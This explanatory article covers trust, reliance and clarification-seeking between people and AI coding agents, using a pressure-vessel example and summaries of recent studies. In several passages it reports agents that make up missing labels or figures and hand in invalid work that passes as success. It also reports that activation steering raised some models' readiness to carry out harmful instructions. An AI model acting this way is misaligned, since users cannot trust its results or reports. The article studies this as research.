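# Mutual dependence and trust between people and AI assistants in problem solving

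## What does it mean for a person and an AI assistant to depend on each other?

A person and an AI assistant depend on each other when each needs something from the other to finish a task. An AI assistant is an AI system that works on a task for a person by answering questions or taking actions. Some assistants, called agents, take many steps on their own between user messages, such as editing files and running commands. People use assistants for work they cannot do or would rather not do. The assistant needs the person to set a goal, supply any facts missing from the files, correct its mistakes, and decide when the result is good enough. Much of the vocabulary for this relation predates today's assistants and comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers, robots and trust between colleagues.

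Suppose an engineer looks after several hundred pressure vessels, the closed tanks and cylinders that hold gas or liquid at high pressure. She wants to know whether any of them has a wall that is too thin. Their data is in a spreadsheet, so she asks an agent to write a program that checks every row.

The simplest textbook formula for the minimum wall thickness of a thin-walled cylinder is t = pr/S, where p is the internal pressure, r the radius and S the stress the steel can safely carry. Design codes add further terms, including for weld quality. For a radius of 500 mm, a pressure of 2 MPa and an allowable stress of 140 MPa, the formula gives a minimum of about 7.1 mm, so an 8 mm wall passes.

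The cycle starts with the engineer, who has to set the goal by specifying which vessels and design code are involved and what counts as a failure. The agent has little more than her message and the spreadsheet. One column is headed "P", and the agent cannot tell whether the figures are in bar or megapascals, which differ by a factor of ten. It needs her to answer that question, but she also needs the agent to ask it, because she has used that spreadsheet for years and would never think to mention the units.

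During the work itself, the person depends on the agent more than it depends on her. She cannot program or doesn't have days to spare for it, so the agent writes and runs the code, needing little from her beyond permission to open the file.

The agent depends on her again to evaluate the program. It can test the program against its own reading of the task, but every test may pass even if that reading is wrong. She sees in the list that the 8 mm vessel has passed. That vessel holds an acid that the plant expects to eat away 3 mm of steel over the vessel's life, so the wall should be at least 10.1 mm thick. Nobody wrote this requirement down. To catch the error, she needed output that she could read and recompute by hand. If she had missed it, the program would have had a silent defect, which is an error that the available checks do not reveal.

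When she corrects the agent, she has to say what is wrong, because "this looks off" would leave it guessing. She also needs the agent to apply the allowance to every vessel in acid service without breaking the rest. At the acceptance stage, the agent can report that its tests pass, but only she, or someone at her firm, can decide that people may rely on this program when operating vessels. To decide well, she needs a plain account of what the agent did not test.

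The outline of this division of labour comes from *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, and machines would do the "routinizable work" in between. Licklider's model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He admitted that he was observing only himself. He expected people to keep setting the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of its work. An agent that designs and writes a whole program already goes well beyond the clerical tasks he had in mind, but the engineer's role is still recognisably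 the one he described.

### Dependence, reliance and trust

In everyday speech these words run together. They name different things, and a person can have any of them without the others.

In *Coactive Design*, a paper on building robots that work alongside people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) define a party as dependent when it lacks a capacity it needs to carry out an activity competently in a given context. Capacity covers knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, including time and energy. A robot that can fetch a can of soda but has too little charge for the trip is dependent, as is an engineer who can program but has too little time. The definition concerns only function. If the agent depends on the engineer for the corrosion allowance, it cannot produce a correct program without that number. This does not imply that the agent has feelings, just as a railway wagon depends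 on its engine (an example Johnson and colleagues use) without having feelings about it.

Reliance is an act: using the other party's output, or letting the other party go ahead. An observer can see it and count it.

The definition of trust used most by later researchers comes from a paper about people at work, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must come from an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Trust is the willingness to take that risk, so a person can trust someone without going on to take it.

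Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Some users may perceive a talking agent that way and others may not, so it would be odd for the concept of trust to depend on this perception. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, avoids this problem by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or automation, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the agent, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it.

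Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (the trusted party wishes the truster well) and integrity (the trusted party keeps to principles that the truster accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is awkward to look for in a program, and Lee and See replace the three factors with counterparts that suit machines. Performance is how well the automation does its job and has done it before. Process is whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do, and whether the user uses it for that. The engineer can assess all three without ascribing goodwill to her agent. She can ask whether its earlier programs were right, whether t = pr/S is the right formula for these vessels, and whether anyone built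 the agent with safety calculations in mind.

Trust, reliance and dependence can occur separately. The engineer may rely on the agent without trusting it if she recomputes by hand every vessel that comes out near the limit. Her checks remove most of the risk, and Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust whenever outside controls take the risk away. She may also trust the agent without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Similarly, an engineer with a single vessel to check will use a calculator even if she trusts the agent. Finally, she may depend on the agent because she has no alternative, for example if her firm's only programmer has left and the inspection is on Monday. She will then use the program whether she trusts it or not, so a colleague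 could not infer trust from her behaviour.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior in interviews with eight computer science graduate students, each lasting 60 to 75 minutes. The students compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some explanations were correct and others contained planted misconceptions. The sources were unlabeled at first, then labeled either accurately or with the labels swapped. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more because of their experience and their knowledge of where students struggle, but rarely went to them for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. They said AI systems were prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but they used them constantly because the systems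 were always available ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one student said) and nobody would judge their questions.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with judgments of competence driving trust and negative social consequences driving reliance. Interviews with eight volunteers from one field cannot establish this, and the students' reliance was self-reported, not observed. The 2 a.m. remark also describes someone with no alternative, which is a simpler explanation than a separation between trust and reliance. The finding challenges earlier theory less than the paper claims, since Lee and See had already written that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The interviews do give believable reasons why students' reliance differs from their trust, and accuracy is not one of them. A student who uses an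 assistant because it is private will probably keep using it after learning that it makes mistakes.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is not always better, because trust should fit the party that receives it. Lee and See call this fit calibration, meaning that a person's trust rises and falls with what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

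Each kind of misfit leads to a different failure, which Lee and See describe using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance isn't warranted. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. For an assistant that provides answers or finished work, the corresponding terms are overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting right output. Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and researchers have devised several ways to measure it.

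People can rely on an AI assistant too much (overreliance) without trusting it too much (overtrust), because reliance is an act and trust is an attitude. One student whom Pal and colleagues interviewed knew that AI systems make mistakes but still used them "way more than I probably should". Such a person would learn nothing new from a warning that the assistant is unreliable.

Calibration on average is also not enough. Lee and See add resolution, how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Suppose the agent reads spreadsheets almost flawlessly but often picks the wrong allowable stress for steel at high temperature. An engineer who gives all its work the same middling trust could be right on average, yet she will waste hours rechecking the spreadsheet columns and accept the stresses without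 enough checking.

Ordinary users probably don't draw such distinctions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom fifteen predictions each from a system that classifies skin lesions. (XAI stands for explainable AI, systems that display some grounds for their output.) Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but they barely distinguished the three. Their calibration also didn't improve over the fifteen cases. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers withheld the correct diagnoses and participants had little to learn from. An engineer who can recompute a row has a far better chance of learning where her agent fails.

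### Required and optional support

Johnson and colleagues use the word interdependence for the relationships that parties set up to manage what they lack while they work on a joint task, not just for the lacks themselves. Setting up such a relationship creates new needs. In their example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to make up for not being able to see, but somebody now has to control where the dog leads, a need that did not exist before the dog arrived. Delegation to an agent works the same way. The engineer hands over the programming because she lacks the skill or the time, but she then has to state goals, limits and exceptions that she would otherwise have kept in her head.

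Johnson and colleagues call support "hard" when the task cannot be done without it, as when a robot has to move something heavier than it can lift. They call it "soft" when either party could manage without it but the work goes better with it, as with remarks such as "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". They observe that the handling of soft support often separates great teams from good ones, but give no measurements for this.

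To find these relationships before building a system, Johnson and colleagues break the task into parts and, for each part, ask who could do it, how well that party would do it alone, and what the other could add. Here is a simplified version of their table for the pressure-vessel program.

| Part of the task | Performer, working alone | What the other party can add | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
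| Choosing vessels and design code | Engineer: able | Agent points out cases that the goal leaves open | Optional |
| Interpreting column "P" | Agent: can only guess | Engineer states the units | Required |
| Writing the code | Agent: able, with some errors | Engineer supplies a vessel with a known answer as a test | Optional |
| Allowing for corrosion | Agent: lacks the figure | Engineer supplies it | Required |
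| Reviewing several hundred results | Engineer: able, but slow | Agent puts the narrowest margins first | Optional |
| Accepting the program | Engineer: able | Agent lists what it left untested | Optional |

The second and fourth rows show how an agent differs from a warehouse robot. A robot too weak to lift a crate visibly stops, but an agent that lacks the corrosion allowance still writes a program that runs, which makes the missing support seem optional. The word "competently" matters in the definition of dependence because the agent can finish the task alone, but not correctly. An earlier robot, from Fong's 2001 thesis, had a milder form of the same problem. It sent its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?", and if no answer came in time, it made the decision itself.

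### Where the two directions are unequal

Johnson and colleagues propose a model that treats the person and the robot as equals. Either may supply the other with an observation, a plan or a decision, and each should be able to observe, predict and direct the other. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ in capability. The engineer and her agent also differ in other ways.

One difference between the person and the AI assistant is who bears the consequences of mistakes. If a vessel bursts, the people beside it suffer, and the engineer may lose her job or her licence. Nothing comparable happens to the agent. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, trust requires having something important to lose, so there is good reason to say that she trusts the agent but little reason to say that it trusts her. Dependence and reliance still go both ways, since the agent needs facts from her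 and acts on what she tells it.

She can also end the session and hire a programmer or do the calculations herself, whereas an agent that stops work cannot find another engineer who knows these vessels. But her freedom to leave depends on how good those alternatives are, and long reliance on the agent may weaken them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983.

From hour to hour, the most important difference between the engineer and the agent is the information each has. The engineer has walked round the plant and knows which tanks hold acid, which gauge reads high and which manager will want the list by Friday. The agent has a spreadsheet and a few sentences, and when both leave out a fact, it often can't tell from them that anything is missing.

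## Who directs the work, and when should the assistant ask?

Someone has to decide what the vessel program is for, which vessels it covers, what counts as a pass and how to write the code. The engineer and her agent can divide those decisions in many ways. She might approve every command the agent runs, or she might type one sentence and leave it to work alone. The division matters most when a fact is missing, because whoever is making the decision has to know the fact, ask for it or guess.

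### Scales of authority

The best-known scale of such arrangements comes from a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It describes ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a job. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions and the computer at most carries them out. The computer works out the options at level 2, suggests one at level 3 and selects one at level 4, though the person may still ignore it. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces what it is about to do in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, does so only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

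At levels 5 and 6, the computer makes the same choice and the operator can block it. The difference is how the robot responds to silence. At level 5 it waits for the operator's approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless he objects, even if he is silent because he has fallen asleep.

A single number is too crude to describe a machine's autonomy in most jobs, because the machine can have full discretion in one part and none in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The engineer's agent might read the spreadsheet and compute every minimum thickness without consulting her, propose a list of failed vessels for her to approve, and have no power to take a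 vessel out of service. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to choose each level first by its effect on the person, including workload and understanding of the situation, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

These scales start from what the machine may do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from what is left for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they name five roles:

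- An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over any part.
- A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, but supplies knowledge and preferences along the way.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off.
- An observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

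Feng and colleagues give an example in which the model, the tools and the request stay fixed and only the role changes. The same comparison can be made with the vessel program.

| Engineer's role | Units of column "P" | Corrosion allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | She writes the conversion, with the agent completing her lines | She adds it if she thinks of it while writing the formula |
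| Collaborator | She sees the agent's conversion in their shared file and can change it | She may notice the gap when she works a few vessels by hand |
| Consultant | The agent asks her | The agent asks her, if it recognises that acid service calls for one |
| Approver | The agent picks a unit and carries on | The agent leaves it out or makes up a figure |
| Observer | The agent picks a unit and records the choice in its log | As for the approver, and she has no way to send a correction |

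If she cannot program, she cannot take the operator's role. She could take the approver's role, but it is a poor fit for this job. At that level the agent contacts its user about blockers, such as a failure it cannot get past, a password it lacks or an action that needs her consent. An unlabelled unit or a missing allowance would not stop the agent from working, so it would ask her for the spreadsheet password but never mention the 3 mm of steel. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver's role for work with many low-stakes decisions, but they leave open how an agent can reliably know which actions are consequential.

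Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They are right that developers can make a very able agent check in at every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. But the test they propose for measuring autonomy separates the two less clearly. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assigns an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. An agent that needs little help on this test is capable, whatever its developers intended about when it should ask.

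Users may also find the roles hard to apply to themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot questionnaire for developers, described in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, but replaced them because participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret. One plausible reason is that a user often has several roles in an afternoon. For example, she may be a consultant on the choice of design code and an observer on file formats.

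### Where developers say they would draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied which level of automation people want. They asked professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest part in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They collected 1,535 answers about particular tasks from 448 developers and placed each on a five-level scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. From lowest to highest, the levels are no AI, AI that suggests, AI that acts only if the developer approves, AI that acts unless the developer vetoes, and AI that acts alone.

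Choudhuri and colleagues identify two boundaries on this scale. At the action boundary, the AI goes from advising to producing the work. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 5 and 6, the developer's sign-off becomes optional. Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight, which crosses the first boundary but not the second. They accepted the least autonomy in design, in work with people, and in tasks they felt defined them as developers. Those with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more.

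Developers who felt more accountable for a task had lower odds of letting AI act on their behalf, and those who identified with a task had lower odds of letting it decide. Mentally demanding tasks, however, made developers more willing to hand over decisions. Such decisions are often hard to check too, so developers may be giving up control where they are least able to tell whether the AI decided well.

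These findings are all stated preferences, and they come from developers who gave substantive written answers. Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. They discarded 412 because the written answers had no substance, and others because they were incomplete, patterned or failed an attention check. Developers who have never thought about where to draw the line are probably underrepresented. The researchers also deliberately set aside whether the AI is good enough for the task, because they wanted to know what AI *should* do, so the results don't show whether the developers' lines are in sensible places.

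### Who decides in practice

The largest body of evidence on what users do comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, credited each one to the user or to Claude, and classified it as planning or execution. Planning decisions settle the aim, the approach and "what counts as done", while execution decisions settle how the work is carried out, such as which files to edit, which programming language to use and which commands to run.

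On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That summary fits the averages but leaves out the other 30 per cent of planning decisions. Deciding what counts as done is part of planning. In the vessel program, that means setting the pass criterion, and an agent that sets it alone has made the decision the engineer most needed to make herself.

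A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. It took about eight per prompt when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. Expertise here has little to do with programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would count as an expert, as would the engineer.

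Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9 per cent to the number of actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures.

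The strictest measure of outcomes was "verified success", which required both that the model judged the user to have achieved the aim and that the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for sessions rated intermediate or higher. So most of the gain comes from a working grasp of the subject, and mastery adds little. When a session ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices and 15 per cent of experts still reached verified success. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success only slightly more often than everyone else, at 34 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

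There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a model rated the transcripts. The company reports that the ratings correlated as expected with automatic records of code changes and agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, which offers some reassurance, but not much. The model also rated both expertise and success from the same text. A user who tells the agent to run the tests looks more expert, and her session is then more likely to contain passing tests. This overlap could account for some of the apparent benefit of expertise.

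A more important limit here is that Anthropic could not see real-world outcomes, including whether anyone used the code. The agent's first version of the vessel program runs and passes its tests. If the engineer had thanked the agent and closed the window, her session would have counted as a verified success, even though the acid tank was still in the list of passes.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The researchers had set the task, so they could check whether the results were valid. The dataset did not record who had left, as the written brief stated. An agent given the brief and no further direction makes up a "left the company" label from some of the columns,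 then predicts that label from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of 90 per cent or more is meaningless. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task and were more likely to hand in something invalid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and steered the agent, and they tended to finish less. Anthropic's finding that experts get more work out of each prompt doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies measured different things. The number of actions per prompt measures how much the agent does from one instruction. An accountant who spells out her reconciliation rules can set off a dozen actions while still making all the planning decisions herself. In Anthropic's data, invalid work might well have passed as a success if the transcript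 ended with running code, 90 per cent accuracy and a satisfied user.

The evidence from Ma and colleagues is limited because their study had only twenty participants, used a task they chose for producing this failure, and allowed half an hour for an assessment that job candidates had several days to complete. They present their findings as hypotheses. In one of these findings, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed while working, so the limits developers reported in Choudhuri's survey may be a poor guide to what they do with an agent.

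### What changes with experience

As users get used to an agent, they tend to use full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of the same product, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

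Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners who approve each action don't need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction. The automatic approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was starting about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily were probably unusual to begin with. Above all, a count of interruptions doesn't measure whether they came at the right moments.

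Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements partway through. The agent might have avoided some of the interruptions for context or corrections by asking a question at the right point.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that 35 per cent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 per cent to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic breaks the questions down by task complexity but not by user experience, so it is unclear whether experienced users get fewer of them. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary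 questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Judging this requires knowing what the request left out, which is rarely clear from a transcript alone, so researchers remove information themselves or start from a full set of requirements.

### What requests leave out

A request is underspecified when it does not settle something the result depends on. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) distinguishes coding requests that are ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The column heading "P" is ambiguous because it has two sensible readings. The engineer's request would be inconsistent if her message named one design code and the spreadsheet another. Her actual request is incomplete because it omits the corrosion allowance.

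Incompleteness has a neat definition in that paper. Let R be the set of stated requirements and H the set of programs that satisfy all of them. The request is incomplete if there is some further requirement r, not in R, such that the correct programs H* are only those that satisfy R and r together:

H* = {h : h satisfies R ∪ {r}} ⊂ H

Every program in H does what the request literally asks, but only those in H* do what the person wants. The vessel program without the allowance is in H but not in H*, which is why it could pass all the agent's tests.

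A careful reader can find ambiguity or inconsistency in the text of a request, but can notice an omission only by knowing what such requests usually contain. Corrosion allowances are standard textbook material, so an agent can know that vessels in acid service need one and ask for the figure, even though it has no way of finding out for itself that this plant uses 3 mm.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether agents do this on software tasks, looking at three steps: detecting that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. The models had difficulty telling underspecified instructions from complete ones. When they did interact with the user on underspecified tasks, they obtained vital information, and in the best case performance improved by 74 per cent over settings without interaction. This suggests that the models' main weakness was failing to see that a question was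 needed.

Training can change this. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* describes further training of the model DeepSeek Coder to ask clarifying questions, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask them when a task is ambiguous. How readily an agent asks is therefore partly its developer's choice, as Feng and colleagues would expect.

The most demanding recent test uses much stronger models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real commissions for new software on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each commission had paid at least 4,000 dollars. The agent receives the client's incomplete request and questions a simulated client, another AI model that has the full requirements. After the questioning ends, the researchers run two separate copies of the agent. One builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. The other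 answers questions about what the client wanted, 512 in total across the 100 tasks. Separate copies are needed because a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would give the copy writing the code a hint about the requirements.

Nine leading models passed between 39 and 67 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the most. It also scored highest on the questions testing understanding of the requirements, at 87.5 per cent, but still failed 33 of the 100 tasks. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which passed 63 per cent, is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

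The scores do not establish that agents now understand clients well and fail mainly at building the software. The questions allow partial credit, whereas a task fails if a single test fails, and misunderstanding one requirement out of five can be enough. Across the nine models, the two scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect straight line). This is consistent with better questions leading to better software, but a stronger model would probably do better at both even if its questions contributed nothing.

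Li and colleagues also made asking easier than it is in ordinary use. They told the agents to clarify critical details, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent notices a gap unprompted, which the models in *Ambig-SWE* struggled to do. Unlike most human clients, the simulated client knew every requirement, and a second model checked each of its replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it.

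Real clients may not know the answer to an assistant's question, or may not understand the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that earlier research had not established which missing information is most valuable to ask about, or whether users can answer the questions they get. It treats value and answerability as properties of a good question, and uses them to train agents that question a simulated user before starting work. An agent can easily list many points that a request leaves open, but it takes skill to choose the few that would change the result and that the particular user can settle.

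### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a question interrupts the user, but a wrong guess creates work to fix later. Wu and colleagues also describe this trade-off. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers to show when asking is better than guessing.

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, R the time it takes to put a wrong guess right, and k the cost to the user of an interruption, both in minutes. If the agent asks, the cost is k. (Assume for now that the user answers, and answers correctly.) If the agent goes ahead, it causes R minutes of rework with probability p, so the expected cost is pR. The agent should ask when

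pR > k

Suppose R = 60 minutes and k = 5 minutes. If the guess has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, going ahead loses 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. That is more than k, so the agent should ask. At 5 per cent, the average loss is 3 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The two options break even when the chance of being wrong is k/R, or about 8 per cent.

This version of the rule assumes that the user notices every wrong guess. The engineer would notice almost any wrong guess about the units at once, because pressures that are off by a factor of ten give absurd wall thicknesses. But the engineer could miss a wrong guess about the corrosion allowance, because a minimum thickness of 7.1 mm looks normal even when it should be 10.1 mm.

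So let d be the chance that the user notices a wrong result, and L the cost of one that she misses. A wrong guess now costs R with probability d and L with probability 1 − d, and the agent should ask when

p(dR + (1 − d)L) > k

Suppose the user catches 40 per cent of wrong results and a missed one loses 600 minutes. At p = 0.05, where the agent would proceed under the simple rule, the expected loss is now 0.05 × (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 600) = 19.2 minutes. That is nearly four times the time lost to an interruption, so the agent should ask. The result changes only because the user can miss a mistake and a missed mistake loses so much time.

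| Chance that the user notices a wrong result | Average cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 8.3% |
| 90% | 114 minutes | 4.4% |
| 40% | 384 minutes | 1.3% |
| 0% | 600 minutes | 0.8% |

With these numbers, an agent facing a 5 per cent risk may proceed without asking only if the user would catch about 93 per cent of wrong results. How often the agent should ask therefore depends on how well the user evaluates the work. Two people who send the same request should sometimes get different numbers of questions, and a developer who sets one threshold for everybody will annoy the careful users or endanger the others. For a pressure vessel, 600 minutes is also far too low a value for L. With a realistic value for a burst tank, the agent should ask about almost any doubt that bears on safety.

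The formula's usefulness depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. An agent that does not notice the missing allowance in effect sets p to zero, so it will not ask, whatever the threshold. The weakness that *Ambig-SWE* found is so damaging because better rules about when to interrupt do not help an agent that fails to notice missing information.

The value of k also varies. The tenth question in an hour probably burdens the user more than the first, and a tired user may start agreeing to whatever the agent proposes, the "rubber stamping" that Feng and colleagues worry about in approvers. One remedy is to ask the questions together at the start, when there is also the least work to redo. The client conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks lend this some support. Of the requirements that were missing from the first request and came out later, on average 69 per cent did so in the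 first quarter of the recorded conversation. The rest came out afterwards, so an agent that can ask only at the beginning will still miss some.

The agent can also carry on and state its assumption where the user will see it, for example "I have assumed no corrosion allowance." This takes very little of her time and, if she reads it, raises d, her chance of catching the mistake. If d rises from 40 to 95 per cent, the expected time lost at p = 0.05 falls from 19.2 minutes to about 4.4, just below the time lost to an interruption.

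Finally, she may be unable to answer. If a is the chance that she can, a question removes only that fraction of the risk, and the agent should ask her when

a × p(dR + (1 − d)L) > k

A novice might catch 40 per cent of wrong results and have a 20 per cent chance of knowing the allowance. At p = 0.05, asking her would save an expected 0.2 × 19.2 = 3.8 minutes, less than the 5 minutes it takes. By the formula, the agent should not ask her, but the expected loss of 19.2 minutes remains. The user least likely to catch a mistake may also be the least able to prevent it by answering. In that case, the agent should suggest asking someone else, such as the person who keeps the plant's corrosion records.

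## What happens when the assistant relies on a user who is mistaken?

People give an assistant information that it cannot check, and some of it is wrong. They also judge its work, and developers train assistants on such judgements, so a mistake that many evaluators share can change how an assistant behaves with everyone who uses it later.

Suppose the engineer has told her agent about the 3 mm corrosion allowance. She then adds that the plant took tank 14 out of acid service last spring, but she is thinking of tank 41. The spreadsheet has no data that would reveal the mistake, and the agent drops the allowance for tank 14. The required thickness falls from 10.1 mm to 7.1 mm, and the tank, which has an 8 mm wall, goes back on the list of tanks that pass.

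### Claims the assistant cannot check

When an assistant trusts a user, Mayer and colleagues' three factors (ability, benevolence and integrity) apply in their original form. Ability is whether the engineer knows the plant, and benevolence is whether she means well by the people who work beside the tank. An agent can usually judge her integrity only from the conversation, for example by whether her account changes between messages or whether she overrides a warning without offering evidence. She would do well on all three and has still mixed up two tanks, so a good opinion of the user isn't enough to show that a particular claim is true.

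*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,000 conversations built around these factors. Each ends with a request and has two possible replies. Both help the user, but only one relies on something she said that the assistant cannot verify. In one conversation, the assistant gives 13 newton metres as the torque for some bolts on a 2018 Camry, and the user answers that the manufacturer has emailed a new figure of 18. The trusting reply accepts 18, while the distrustful one tells her to use 18 if the updated sheet confirms it and 13 otherwise.

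The researchers then looked for a way to control which reply a model gives. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Using 1,800 of the conversations, they found a list of numbers v for each layer that makes the trusting reply more likely when added to the activations and the distrustful reply more likely when subtracted. If h stands for a layer's activations, the change is

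h → h + αv

where α sets the strength and direction. The model's own parameters stay the same. On the other 200 conversations, raising α made the replies rely more on the user's claims and lowering it made them rely less, in all six models tested. In security tests, lowering α generally made the models less likely to carry out harmful instructions, and raising it made most of them more likely to do so.

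Lasnier and colleagues call this trust, arguing that an assistant becomes vulnerable when its answer depends on a claim that may be false. They take no position on what a model experiences. Reliance is the better word, since the assistant has nothing to lose. A judge model made the comparisons, and its judgements matched human ratings on 78 per cent of 60 samples. The learned direction may also include related tendencies such as general doubt.

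The bigger limitation is that the conversations have no right answer. The model Claude Opus 5 wrote them, so there is no fact about whether the manufacturer sent that email. The experiment shows that reliance on users can be raised or lowered, but not whether any setting makes a model accept true claims and question false ones. With α turned down, the engineer's agent might ask for proof about tank 14, but it might also ask for proof of the 3 mm allowance, which she had right.

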